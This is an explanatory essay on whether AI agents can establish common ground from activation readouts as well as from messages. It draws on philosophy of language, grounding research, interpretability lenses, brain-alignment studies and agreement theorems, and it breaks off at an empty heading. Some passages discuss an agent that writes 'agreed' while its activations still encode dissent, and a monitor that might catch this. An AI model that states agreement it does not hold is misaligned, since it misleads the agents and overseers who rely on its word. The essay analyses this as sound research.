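# Can AI agents establish common ground from their internal representations rather than from what they say?

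## What is common ground, and how do speakers confirm it?

Common ground is what the people in a conversation share and can openly treat as shared. Someone who says "she's late again" relies on it, because the listener must already have the same woman in mind to understand the sentence. Philosophers and linguists use the idea to explain how people refer to things and what an assertion changes, and psychologists have studied how speakers build common ground as they talk. AI agents, language models that work on a task in groups and send each other messages, now need to build common ground too. Researchers can partly read the numbers that a language model computes internally, so they could in principle compare what two agents represent, whereas people have to rely on what the other person says.

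Two people can have the same information without sharing it openly. The philosopher Bart Geurts gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). Betty is coming to town tomorrow, and she emails Fred and then Barney separately to tell them. In a second scenario, she sends one email addressed to both. Both men have the same information in either case, but after the separate emails, neither knows that the other has heard. If Fred then asks Barney "What time shall we meet her?", he should expect Barney to be confused. After the joint email, he can ask the same question and expect an answer.

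### Shared information, mutual belief and common knowledge

After the separate emails Fred and Barney have shared information: each has it, whether or not either knows that the other does. To describe what the joint email adds, Geurts counts orders of belief. Let $p$ be the proposition that Betty will be in town tomorrow, and let $E$ stand for "everyone in the group believes that". Then

$$E^1 p = E\,p, \qquad E^{n+1} p = E\,(E^n p).$$

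Mutual belief of order $n$ means that every level of belief up to $n$ holds. At level 1 everyone believes $p$, at level 2 everyone believes that everyone believes $p$, and so on. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish stopped at level 3. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, starting with everyone knowing $p$ and everyone knowing that everyone knows it. Because it requires knowledge rather than belief, it is stricter than common ground in another way. Nobody can know a falsehood, but two people can have one as common ground, such as that Napoleon was Greek.

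The separate emails establish only order 1. Suppose Betty still writes separately but adds to each email, "I've told the other one too." Fred then believes that Barney believes $p$, and Barney believes the same of Fred, so order 2 holds. Order 3 fails because Fred has no reason to think that Barney's email mentioned him. For all Fred knows, Barney thinks Fred hasn't been told, so the question about meeting "her" might still puzzle Barney. With the joint email, each man sees both names at the top and sees that the other can see them too. As long as each trusts the other to read the email and draw the obvious conclusions, every order holds.

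*Common Knowledge* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives an old puzzle in which the higher levels clearly make a difference. Some diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face.

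Suppose exactly two diners, Ann and Bea, are messy. Each can see the other's face, so both know before the announcement that at least one diner is messy. But Ann doesn't know that Bea knows this, because if Ann's own face were clean, Bea would see only clean faces. After the announcement, Ann knows that Bea knows. When neither moves at the first ring, Ann can work out that Bea must have seen another messy face, which can only be Ann's. Bea reasons the same way, and both reach for a napkin at the second ring. With $k$ messy diners, the same reasoning takes $k$ rings. So when at least two diners are messy, the cook tells them all something they already knew, but the announcement still lets them work out whether their own faces are messy.

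The diners are ideal reasoners, and real people are not. Geurts finds the arguments for infinitely many levels of actual belief weak, and he thinks the bounded version coherent. Theorists also disagree over whether common ground consists of beliefs at all, or of something like commitments. What survives these disputes is the gap between order 1 and everything above it. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Vanderschraaf and Sillari use "mutual knowledge" for the bare case in which each person knows, while many writers on conversation use it for common ground.)

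### How speakers ground what they say

Common ground is harder to establish than Betty's joint email suggests. Many theories of discourse assume that once a speaker has uttered the right sentence, its content joins the common ground, but Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, showed how much can go wrong in between. Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not be listening. He may hear "She's sleeping", think that Ann means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case, Ann's view of their common ground changes in a way that Bob's does not, and later remarks that build on it will increase the difference.

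Grounding prevents this. Clark and Schaefer say that speaker and listener try to reach a grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance, assuming that evidence of a certain strength from the listener will be enough to show understanding. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives that evidence. The two phases together make up a contribution, so a contribution requires both people.

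Clark and Schaefer's main example comes from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of casual British conversations, secretly taped. One man asks another "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off. The second says "pardon", so the first repeats the question. The second says "oh" and then answers that Norman gets only Friday and Monday off. Clark and Schaefer count four turns to get this one question asked. The "oh" only asserts that the second man has understood, while his answer shows how he understood the question. If he had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have learned at once that he had taken it as a question about money.

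Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continued attention
2. starting on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer
3. acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh"
4. demonstration, such as a paraphrase
5. display, which means repeating the speaker's words

This seems to lead to an endless regress, because an "uh huh" is itself an utterance that the other party has to hear and understand. They propose that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before, and two or three rounds are normally enough. For example, when a caller in the corpus reads out a book number, the other party repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other party says thank you and moves on.

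How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time, which people don't usually do with gossip. They also argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood. A speaker who watched only for signs of trouble would often assume understanding with little justification, since a listener who has misheard "leaving" as "sleeping" doesn't notice the mistake and so shows no sign of it.

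The medium also affects how people confirm common ground. Two people in a room can nod, hold each other's gaze, and time an "mm" to the exact word it answers. Letters and email lack these signals, but they offer what Clark and Brennan call reviewability (the reader can go back over a message) and revisability (the writer can change it before sending it). Agents that exchange text are in much the same position as people who write letters. Continued attention, the evidence that takes people the least effort to give, doesn't appear in a transcript, so an agent has to write something to show understanding. People often leave this out when they write. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* compares two collections of task dialogues. Over 93 percent of substantive turns drew some grounding response in spoken planning sessions, compared with 41 percent in a mystery-solving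 task that people carried out by typed messages and a shared whiteboard. The tasks differ as well as the media, so the gap is not all due to typing. Traum suggests that people treat what stays visible on a whiteboard as common ground without further confirmation.

### Grounding acts, and a worked exchange

Traum points out that an agent could apply the two-phase account only afterwards, not during a conversation, because nothing in an utterance shows whether the presentation has finished. Suppose a planner writes "Move the boxcar to Corning." The presentation is complete if the next message is "ok", but not if the planner goes on with "and load it with oranges". Traum's alternative is to label each utterance as it arrives and track the state of each unit of content. The labels are seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement, and cancel.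 A unit counts as grounded once the other party has acknowledged it, though a later repair can reopen it.

An invented example illustrates how the labels are used. Agents A and B are advising a traveller on how to get to the airport. They first agree on two premises, but later disagree.

| Move | Grounding act | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A writes that the flight leaves at nine | initiate unit 1 | unit 1 awaits acknowledgement |
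| B asks whether that means morning or evening | request repair | unit 1 awaits a repair from A |
| A specifies the morning | repair | unit 1 awaits acknowledgement |
| B infers that the traveller must reach the terminal by seven | acknowledge unit 1, initiate unit 2 | unit 1 grounded, unit 2 awaits acknowledgement |
| A confirms seven, and proposes a car because of the heavy luggage | acknowledge unit 2, initiate unit 3 | unit 2 grounded, unit 3 awaits acknowledgement |
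| B grants that the luggage is heavy, but prefers the train because it runs on time | acknowledge unit 3, initiate unit 4 | unit 3 grounded, unit 4 awaits acknowledgement |

If B had replied only "OK" to the first message, unit 1 would have counted as grounded even if B had thought the flight left in the evening. B's inference about seven o'clock is better evidence of understanding, because if B had misread the message, B would have given a wrong time, which A could have noticed.

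The last row shows that unit 3, the proposal to take a car, is grounded although B rejects it. In Traum's scheme, an acknowledgement shows that an agent has understood, and he avoids the word "acceptance" because readers might take it for agreement with the content. Both agents can use the nine o'clock flight and the seven o'clock deadline as premises because they also go along with them, which the label "acknowledge" does not record. "Yes" and "OK" can show that an agent or a person has understood what was said, goes along with it, or both.

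Researchers still use and refine these acts. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026) replaces the division into grounded and ungrounded with nine degrees, ranking content that a listener has repeated back above content that the listener has only acknowledged. The top degree, "assumed", covers material that both participants already know. This definition needs qualifying, because after Betty's separate emails both men knew the same thing but neither could assume that the other knew it.

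### What an agent is, and what a readout is

It is hard to test whether two people have a mutual belief. Traum notes that experiments on grounding often leave open whether the participants needed mutual understanding or whether one participant's understanding would have been enough. He adds that computer systems may make better test beds, because a researcher can examine a system's representations as well as its behaviour. He was writing about dialogue programs whose designers had decided what each data structure stood for. Nobody has decided what a language model's internal representations stand for, so examining them takes more work.

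Here, an agent is a language model together with its context, meaning the instructions, the question and the messages so far. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in context. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the vector at that position. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses a matrix, $W_U$, to convert the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these scores to pick the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

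A readout is any method that translates activations into a claim about what they encode. One common kind is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text or the task from the activations. Another is a lens, which turns a vector from the middle of the stack into a ranking of words. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, use two lenses. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, at the position where the agent's answer begins. The logit lens computes

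$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell),$$

which treats the intermediate vector as though it had already come out of the last layer (norm is a rescaling step). The Jacobian lens computes

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

where $h_L$ is the residual stream at the last layer. The matrix $J_\ell$ records how small changes at layer $\ell$ change the final vector, averaged over many positions in ordinary text. Multiplying by it carries the intermediate vector forward to the form it would tend to have at the output.

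Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The answer is Madrid, and the word "Spain" never appears. If a lens ranks "Spain" near the top at the position where the answer begins, that is evidence that the model worked out the country as a step toward naming the city. But the ranking means little without a comparison, because a lens always ranks something near the top. Ni and Zou check whether the unstated entity ranks in the top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated entity of the same kind, using models with vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens.

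### Three records of one agent's view

If A's next message in the earlier example insists on the car and B replies, "The car, then," there are three places to look for evidence of whether B has been persuaded.

The first record is B's public message. It contains stated agreement, which is agreement expressed where the other agent can see it, and it is the only record A has. The second is B's private answer. Whoever runs the system can ask B the question separately, with B's context intact, and keep the reply from A. B might now answer "the train". *Believed but Not Said* (2026) pairs the two records turn by turn for agents in group discussions. The comparison draws on a distinction social psychologists made in the 1950s between public compliance, which means outwardly going along with the group, and private acceptance.

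But a private answer is still something the agent writes in reply to a prompt, and the added question may affect the reply. The third record is B's activations. A researcher can save them while B is composing the public message, without asking B anything, and a readout might then show that they still encode the train's punctuality. The researcher has to choose a readout to interpret the activations, and that readout may be wrong. Even a correct one shows only that information is present. Ni and Zou describe what they read as a represented premise and "not a belief".

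### Where the question comes from

In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose recovering common ground from agents' activations, so that communication rests on "true cognitive overlap". They observe that communication often starts from common ground, which usually means confirming shared beliefs before turning to disagreements. In their example, two agents choose how to get to the airport. One weighs luggage and speed and picks a car, while the other weighs speed and punctuality and picks a train, so they share a concern for speed. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues take each agent's activations at the last token it generated and treat all of these together as the product of hidden factors. A factor counts as shared if it influences both agents' activations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a method can separate the shared factors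 from the rest.

Even if the method worked perfectly and found that both agents' activations represented speed, this would establish only shared information, order 1 on Geurts's scale. The agents would be in the same position as Fred and Barney after the separate emails. Zheng and colleagues' system goes further by telling the agents which factors it recovered and who shares them. This is closer to Betty's added line about having told the other one. It would match her joint email only if each agent could also tell that the other had received the same notice, and if both had grounds to trust it. Whether AI agents can establish common ground from their internal representations therefore depends on how well activations reveal what two agents have in common, and on what would entitle the agents to rely on the result openly.

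## Does common ground consist of beliefs, commitments or matching representations?

Two AI agents are planning a conference for a client, and each writes "the budget is fixed" in their shared thread. Whether a researcher could confirm that this is common ground by examining the agents' activations depends on what common ground is, and theorists disagree about that.

Common ground requires more than a list of what both agents take to be true. In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker modelled it as the set of possible worlds that fit everything the speakers have agreed on. If the agents have settled the budget but not the venue, every world in the set has the same budget, but the venue varies. Geurts objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that two people who merely happened to have the same information could have the same set. Something besides the content must therefore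 make it common ground. Philosophers have proposed the speakers' beliefs about each other, the evidence available to them, and the commitments they make by speaking. Some psychologists think that ordinary conversation needs much less, and relies mostly on representations that have come to match.

### Beliefs, and claims granted for the sake of argument

On the mentalist view, common ground consists of mental states. For Bach and Harnish it is mutual belief, limited to a few levels. Geurts shows how a single message can produce this. Call the agents A and B, let $p$ be the proposition that the budget is fixed, and let $E^n$ again stand for $n$ levels of "both believe that". Suppose A writes that the budget is fixed, and that both agents take it for granted, through all $n$ levels, that A is sincere and that B trusts A. Then

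$$E^n(\text{A believes } p) \quad \text{and} \quad E^n(\text{B believes } p),$$

which together give $E^n(E\,p)$. If anyone who believes that they believe $p$ also believes $p$, then $E^n p$ follows. So the message adds to the common ground only because A and B already had some, about A's sincerity and B's trust.

Internal checks are most useful under this view, since everything it requires is inside the agents. A readout showing that A's activations encode a flexible budget while A writes that the budget is fixed would be evidence against A's sincerity. But finding a fixed budget in both agents' activations would establish only the first level. The researcher would also have to find a representation in B of what A thinks about the budget, and one in A of what B thinks.

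Failing to find one would not prove that the belief is missing. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer observed that an Oxford don can know that his grandmother was never married to Mussolini even if he has never thought about it, since he would infer it at once if asked. B might likewise work out A's view of the budget only when it needs to, and until then a probe would have nothing to detect. Geurts replies that this helps with the first few levels of nested belief at most, because nobody would readily claim to know something at the seventy-sixth level.

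People also build conversations on claims they do not believe. Stalnaker's later work therefore defines common ground as mutual acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as true, perhaps only for some purpose, as a mathematician does with an assumption she hopes to refute. Suppose B tells A about a note hinting that the client could find more money. A proposes that they plan as though the budget were fixed, and B agrees. Both can now rely on a fixed budget, although both know that B doubts it. A probe might correctly show that B's activations encode a flexible budget, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the agents lack common ground. The researcher would learn more by checking which figure B uses when it compares venues. Stalnaker still treats belief as the default, so a mismatch between what B writes and what B represents is a reason to investigate further.

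He also allows for the opposite case, in which people share a belief but will not use it openly. Geurts gives the example of a driver caught speeding who asks whether there is any way to settle the matter right now. Everyone understands that this is a bribe, and nobody has to admit it. Stalnaker would leave the offer out of the common ground. Geurts finds this inconsistent, because Stalnaker also holds that people mutually accept whatever they mutually believe. The case is also a problem for internal checks, because A and B could both represent that the client has more money, and each could represent that the other knows, while neither was willing to plan on it.

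### Reasons to believe

David Lewis, in his 1969 book on convention, built common ground out of reasons to believe instead of beliefs. A proposition $p$ is common ground for a group in a situation $S$ if three conditions hold:

1. Each member of the group has reason to believe that $S$ obtains.
2. $S$ indicates to each member that all the others have such a reason too.
3. $S$ also indicates to each member that $p$ is true.

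"Indicates" here means "gives reason to believe". In the example, $S$ is the situation in which both agents receive a thread that contains both messages and names both recipients. Having the thread gives each agent reason to believe that it is in $S$. The names at the top give each agent reason to think that the other is in the same position, and the messages give both reason to believe that the budget is fixed. With some further assumptions about how the agents reason and what background they share, the conditions generate reasons to believe at every level, without end. (Lewis's own proof had gaps, which later writers have filled in several ways.)

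Common ground doesn't require infinitely many beliefs, because people can have a reason to believe something without believing it. Geurts writes that reasons to believe are not beliefs "any more than reasons to complain are complaints". People form actual beliefs about each other's beliefs for only the first few levels, since each level takes more inference than the last.

A researcher checking for common ground of this kind would start with the thread and the record of who received it. The researcher could use activations to answer the narrower question of whether the agents drew the conclusions they had reason to draw. If B overlooked A's message, a readout might show that B never formed the belief, but it would not show whether a belief was justified. Suppose neither agent had posted anything, and each had invented a message from the client about a fixed budget, as language models sometimes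 do. Their activations could match closely, but neither would have a good reason to rely on the budget, let alone on the other agent.

### Commitments

On the normative view, common ground consists of commitments. Unlike beliefs and reasons to believe, which belong to individuals, a commitment is a relation between people. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that anyone who asserts a claim commits to justifying it when challenged. Geurts, who also defends a normative view, writes $C_{AB}(p)$ for A's commitment to B that $p$ is true. According to *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019), this commitment requires A to act consistently with $p$ and allows B to act on $p$ and hold A responsible for the consequences if $p$ is false.

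B can accept A's commitment without sharing it. If B replies, "Are you sure? The client mentioned extra money," then B treats A as standing behind the claim but does not stand behind it too. (This is a different sense of "accept" from Stalnaker's.) Geurts argues that nobody can have a commitment to someone who refuses to accept it. If Fred promises Wilma to mow the lawn and she tells him that he must be joking, she can't hold him to it later. Every commitment therefore brings others with it:

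$$C_{AB}(p) \;\Rightarrow\; C_{BA}(C_{AB}(p)) \;\Rightarrow\; C_{AB}(C_{BA}(C_{AB}(p))) \;\Rightarrow\; \dots$$

Geurts equates common ground with shared commitments. When both agents write that the budget is fixed, they share a commitment to that claim, so on his view it is common ground between them.

On this view, inspecting the agents' internals could neither establish common ground nor rule it out. If B writes "agreed" to a budget limit while its activations encode a flexible budget, B is still committed to the limit, as a liar would be. It must not later write as though more money were available, or book a hall that costs too much. Geurts even allows that someone can have a commitment without suspecting it. It is less clear what it would mean to hold a language model responsible. A can object when B breaks a commitment, and the people who run the system can block any booking over the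 limit, but B has no reputation to lose unless someone keeps a record of its conduct.

Geurts thinks mentalist and normative accounts complement each other, because people by default believe what they commit themselves to, at least where it matters in practice. His claim is about people, and only experiments can show whether it holds for language models.

### Matching representations

Conversation is usually easy, which would be surprising if speakers had to keep track of all this. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, explain this ease in terms of alignment. Two speakers are aligned at a given level of language when they have the same representation at that level. The most important level is the situation model, a speaker's representation of what the conversation is about, including who is involved, where, when and why.

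Speakers become aligned mainly through priming: hearing an expression makes a listener more likely to use it. In one experiment Pickering and Garrod describe, people who had just heard a partner say "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" tended to use the same construction when describing their own next picture. They did so more often if that picture called for the same verb, which suggests that alignment at one level promotes alignment at others. Over time the speakers' situation models also come to match, mostly without anyone proposing a definition or asking for agreement. Pickering and Garrod call the resulting overlap implicit common ground. Speakers work out what the other person knows mainly when something goes wrong or when they want to deceive.

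The evidence on how much people track each other's knowledge is mixed. Pickering and Garrod cite a study in which listeners at first considered objects that they knew the speaker could not see. In another study, listeners who knew that the speaker was unaware of an object looked at it less from the start. Pickering and Garrod respond that the second task was repetitive and that the experimenters explicitly told listeners what the speaker didn't know.

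Interactive alignment comes closer than the philosophical accounts to what Zheng and colleagues want to recover from AI agents. It also explains why speakers need something in common before they can disagree. Two people arguing about whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain must mean the same parties by those names and have roughly the same idea of their politics. Garrod and Pickering (2004) add in *Why is conversation so easy?* that people lying to each other also have to understand each other. So even a perfect match between situation models would not show that A and B agree about the budget.

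Matching words can also hide different situation models. Pickering and Garrod mention two people who both talk about John without realising that they mean different Johns. Similarly, A might write "the budget is fixed" to mean that the total can't change, while B uses the same words to mean that someone has corrected an error in the spreadsheet. Activations could add most to the thread in such cases, because a language model should represent the two senses of "fixed" differently. Branigan, in *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, argues that people's situation models align only partly, because speakers get evidence of them only indirectly, through language. Activations would be more direct evidence. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same thread will probably compute similar activations whether or not they have settled anything, so a researcher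 would need to know how similar the activations would be if the agents had settled nothing.

### What recordings of two brains show

Neuroscientists who compare brains have the same problem. One solution is to compare real partners with people who never communicated with each other. Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues used this method in *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning* (2014) to test whether people understand each other through priming or through a shared idea of how they are using a signal. The researchers scanned both members of each pair at once with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

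The pairs played a game without words, which *Conceptual Alignment* (Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, 2016) describes in detail. One player sees where both players' shapes should end up and has five seconds to convey this by moving their own shape around a grid. The partner must work out where her shape belongs and which way it should point. Some players wiggle their shape once for each time the partner should rotate hers, while others find different solutions, so the same movement can mean different things in different pairs. Each pair had already solved some of the problems in training, and the rest were new.

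In part of the right temporal lobe, activity rose and fell together more in real pairs than in random pairs, which the researchers made by combining players from different games. These shared changes were slower than the individual signals, which Stolk and colleagues take as evidence against priming as the basic mechanism of mutual understanding. But the extra coherence appeared only on new problems, not on familiar ones, where the players had more common ground because they already knew what each other's movements meant. Coherence of this kind seems to accompany building common ground, so low coherence does not show that a pair lacks common ground.

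In *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, Sievers, Welker and colleagues (2024) studied how conversation affects people's brain activity afterwards. They scanned 49 business students who watched silent film clips with ambiguous stories. Nine groups of three to six then spent up to 15 minutes per clip trying to agree on what was happening, while a control group of nine had no discussion. Everyone then watched the clips again in the scanner, along with new scenes from the same films. Brain activity had become more alike within the groups that talked, and the similarity carried over to the new scenes, which nobody had discussed.

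This alignment only weakly predicted agreement. Pairs whose survey answers became more alike also tended to become more alike in brain activity, but the correlation was 0.09, so one accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in the other. High-status participants talked more, and their groups rated them as more influential (a correlation of 0.74), yet status was associated with slightly less influence on other people's brain activity (−0.05). Sievers and colleagues suggest that these participants may have won public compliance without private acceptance. An internal check is supposed to reveal that kind of gap, but a correlation of −0.05 is weak evidence that there was one.

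People's brain activity can also become more alike when they have not agreed on anything relevant. In *Having a chat and then watching a movie* (2024), pairs talked and then watched a film that was new to them and that they had not discussed, so they could not have reached a consensus about it. Activity in an area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet was more alike than before they talked, and the increase was larger than in pseudo-pairs, whose members had each talked to someone else.

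None of these correlations show what anyone is thinking. Two people's brains might respond alike because both think the budget is fixed, because both think it is flexible, or because they turn their attention to money at the same moments. Readouts from language models can be more specific, since a researcher can train a probe on one particular claim.

### Is common ground public by nature?

Geurts writes that the pink marble in his pocket is part of the context whenever he talks to someone, but is not common ground until he reveals it. Someone could object to internal checks on the same grounds. Whatever a researcher finds in an agent's activations has yet to be revealed, and once the agent reveals it, anyone can read it in the thread. If common ground consists of commitments, the objection is more fundamental, because a commitment was never inside either agent.

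The best reply draws on Harris's criticism of Geurts. People make commitments to influence what they and others do later, and Harris argues that a commitment can't have that influence if nobody knows about it. In his example, a speaker commits himself to $p$, but a rare shared delusion makes both parties think he committed himself to the opposite. Nothing in Geurts's theory seems to cancel the original commitment, yet both people will act on the commitment they think he made.

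AI agents could end up in the same position without any delusion. Suppose the system shortens the thread to save space, and the summary both agents receive wrongly records the budget as flexible. They are still committed to the fixed budget they agreed to in the full thread, but both plan a conference the client can't afford. Someone could find this problem just by reading the summary. Activations would be more useful where the text gives no hint of a problem, such as when B has written "agreed" but its activations still encode a flexible budget. If that pattern reliably came before overspending, A would have a reason to wait before paying a deposit.

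Harris also thinks that commitments come from intentions. Two people who bake a cake together each intend their parts of the plan to fit together. If one tells the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it first, she undermines a plan she helped make, and the other can fairly complain. On this account, B's intentions help explain both why B has a commitment about the budget and whether B will keep it. Someone who only pretends to cooperate has no shared intention to violate, and Harris says the wrong in that case is deception.

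The reply gives internal checks a use, but it doesn't show that a readout could detect a commitment. If B overspends, A's complaint is based on what B wrote. B is still bound by its word even if a forecast showed that it would overspend, and forecasting that B would stay within the budget could not commit B to doing so.

Activations can also be made public. Geurts says that he could reveal his marble "verbally, manually, or otherwise", and sending a readout to both agents might be one of the other ways. If a monitor reported to A and B together that B's activations encode a flexible budget, and both had reason to trust the report, this fact about B could become common ground on the mentalist view or on Lewis's. But B would not have committed itself to anything. B would be like the speeding driver who has not openly offered a bribe, although everyone understands what he means, and A would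 still have to ask B whether the budget is fixed.

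## How far can talk alone establish common ground?

An agent can ask another what it thinks with a single message, and under ideal conditions two agents who keep telling each other what they think cannot go on disagreeing. *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before either has seen any evidence. Each then sees some evidence and arrives at a new probability for an event, called a posterior. The paper proves that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal, even if neither person knows what the other has seen.

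The proof takes a few lines. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives event $A$ the probability $p$ and Bob gives it $q$. Let $E$ be the set of possibilities that everything they commonly know leaves open. Alice's evidence divides $E$ into cells $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each thing she might have seen. She must assign $p$ in every cell, since otherwise Bob could not be sure that she assigns $p$. Averaging over the cells gives

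$$P(A \mid E) = \sum_i P(C_i \mid E)\,P(A \mid C_i) = p.$$

Bob's evidence divides the same $E$ into different cells, and the same averaging gives $q$. So $p = q$.

### Exchanging beliefs and exchanging evidence

Aumann's theorem leaves open how the posteriors become common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) described one way this can happen. Alice announces her probability. Bob treats it as a clue to what she has seen, updates his own probability, and announces the result. Alice then does the same with Bob's number, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if each person could have seen only finitely many things, the two eventually settle on the same number.

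Sometimes the probability a speaker announces reveals nothing about what they saw. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look at it privately, and someone asks them how likely it is that the coins match. Alice says 1/2 whether her coin shows heads or tails, and so does Bob. Their agreement is immediately common knowledge, and repeating their probabilities changes nothing. If Alice instead said that her coin shows heads, Bob would know whether the coins match.

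A perfect readout of each agent's belief about whether the coins match would also give 1/2 for both, so it would be no better than asking them. A useful check has to read the evidence behind the belief, which here is the face each agent saw. Looking for what the two agents share would also miss this evidence, because each coin affects only one agent's activations and the agents have only their uncertainty in common.

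Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If both coins are slightly bent, so that each lands heads 51 percent of the time, Alice says 51 percent if she saw heads and 49 percent if she saw tails. Bob can tell from her number which side she saw and work out the answer in one step. But this depends on exact numbers. Agents that talk in ordinary language often round, and an agent that writes "about even" in both cases doesn't reveal what it saw.

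Two people who hold the same belief can also learn something by telling each other so. A blog review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side nine times in ten. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90 percent sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says this, Benjamin goes up to about 94 percent, because she may have seen the other flip. If they told each other which flip they had seen, they would end at 90 percent if it was the same one and about 99 percent if it was not. A monitor that found "90 percent" in both of them and reported a match would have stopped before they had learned what they could from each other. Similarly, two AI agents that cite the same document have one piece of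 evidence between them.

An observer also cannot tell from a transcript whether the parties have finished. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two perfectly rational people take turns saying 1/4, four times in all, and then both say 3/4. After the first statement, each "1/4" rules out possibilities in which the speaker would have been certain, even though the repetition looks like settled agreement. They prove that almost any finite series of opinions could come from two rational people. The only restriction is that when one claims certainty, the other must agree immediately.

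### How many messages agreement needs

Perhaps real people disagree because the ideal conversation would take absurdly long. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, started from this conjecture and ended up refuting it. Alice and Bob are estimating some quantity between 0 and 1. If they announce their estimates in turn, then after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages they agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. To agree to within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages, however much each of them knows.

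The argument tracks the average square of the estimates. Let $X$ be the estimate Alice announces and $Y$ Bob's estimate after hearing it. Bob has taken her number into account, so over all the things he might have seen, his departures from it average out to zero. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[X^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-X)^2].$$

As long as the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each message raises the average square by more than that. The average square cannot exceed 1, so only a limited number of messages can do this.

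Aaronson bounds the number of messages agents need to reach agreement, whether or not they are right. He points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree without exchanging any messages. The two people with the coins also both say 1/2 from the start, although neither ignores any evidence.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, the two agents' pieces of evidence must be substitutes, so that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The coins fail this condition because either one is useless alone, but together they settle the question. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) shows that a weak version of the condition is not enough. Suppose Alice and Bob both see the same coin, and each also gets a private bit, 0 or 1. After heads their bits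 match 90 percent of the time, and after tails they differ 90 percent of the time. Both therefore put the chance that the bits differ at 10 percent after heads and 90 percent after tails. They agree from the start and sound fairly confident, though comparing bits would have made them certain.

Agreement also may not last, because Aaronson counts the agents as done the first time their estimates come close. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs games in which each agent observes one of $k$ values, and the first exchange of beliefs reveals only whether a value lies at the edge of the range. The number of steps to lasting agreement grows in proportion to $k$, whereas stating the value directly takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, or ten bits for 1,024 values.

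Ideal reasoners of this kind do not exist. Aaronson's own method for imitating them with limited computing power takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which he calls impractical. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, ask for much less. In their main example, a doctor and a prediction model discuss one case a day and learn the outcome afterwards. For a given round of the conversation on day $t$, let $p_t$ be the model's prediction, $q_t$ the doctor's prediction just before it, and $y_t$ the outcome. The model is "conversation calibrated" if, for all values $v$ and $v'$,

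$$\sum_t \mathbb{1}[p_t = v]\;\mathbb{1}[q_t = v']\,(p_t - y_t) = 0,$$

where the sum covers the days on which the conversation got that far. So on the days when the model said 70 percent after the doctor had said 40, the event must have happened 70 percent of the time. The doctor has to meet the same condition in return.

If both parties meet this condition, they agree to within $\varepsilon$ after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, which matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones. If they only tell each other which action they recommend, $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds are enough. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any prediction model into one that meets the condition. This method needs a long run of cases with known outcomes, and two agents negotiating a single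 contract have no such record. Meeting the condition doesn't help with the coins either. Two agents who always say 1/2 are perfectly calibrated, because fair coins match half the time.

### Same words, different meanings

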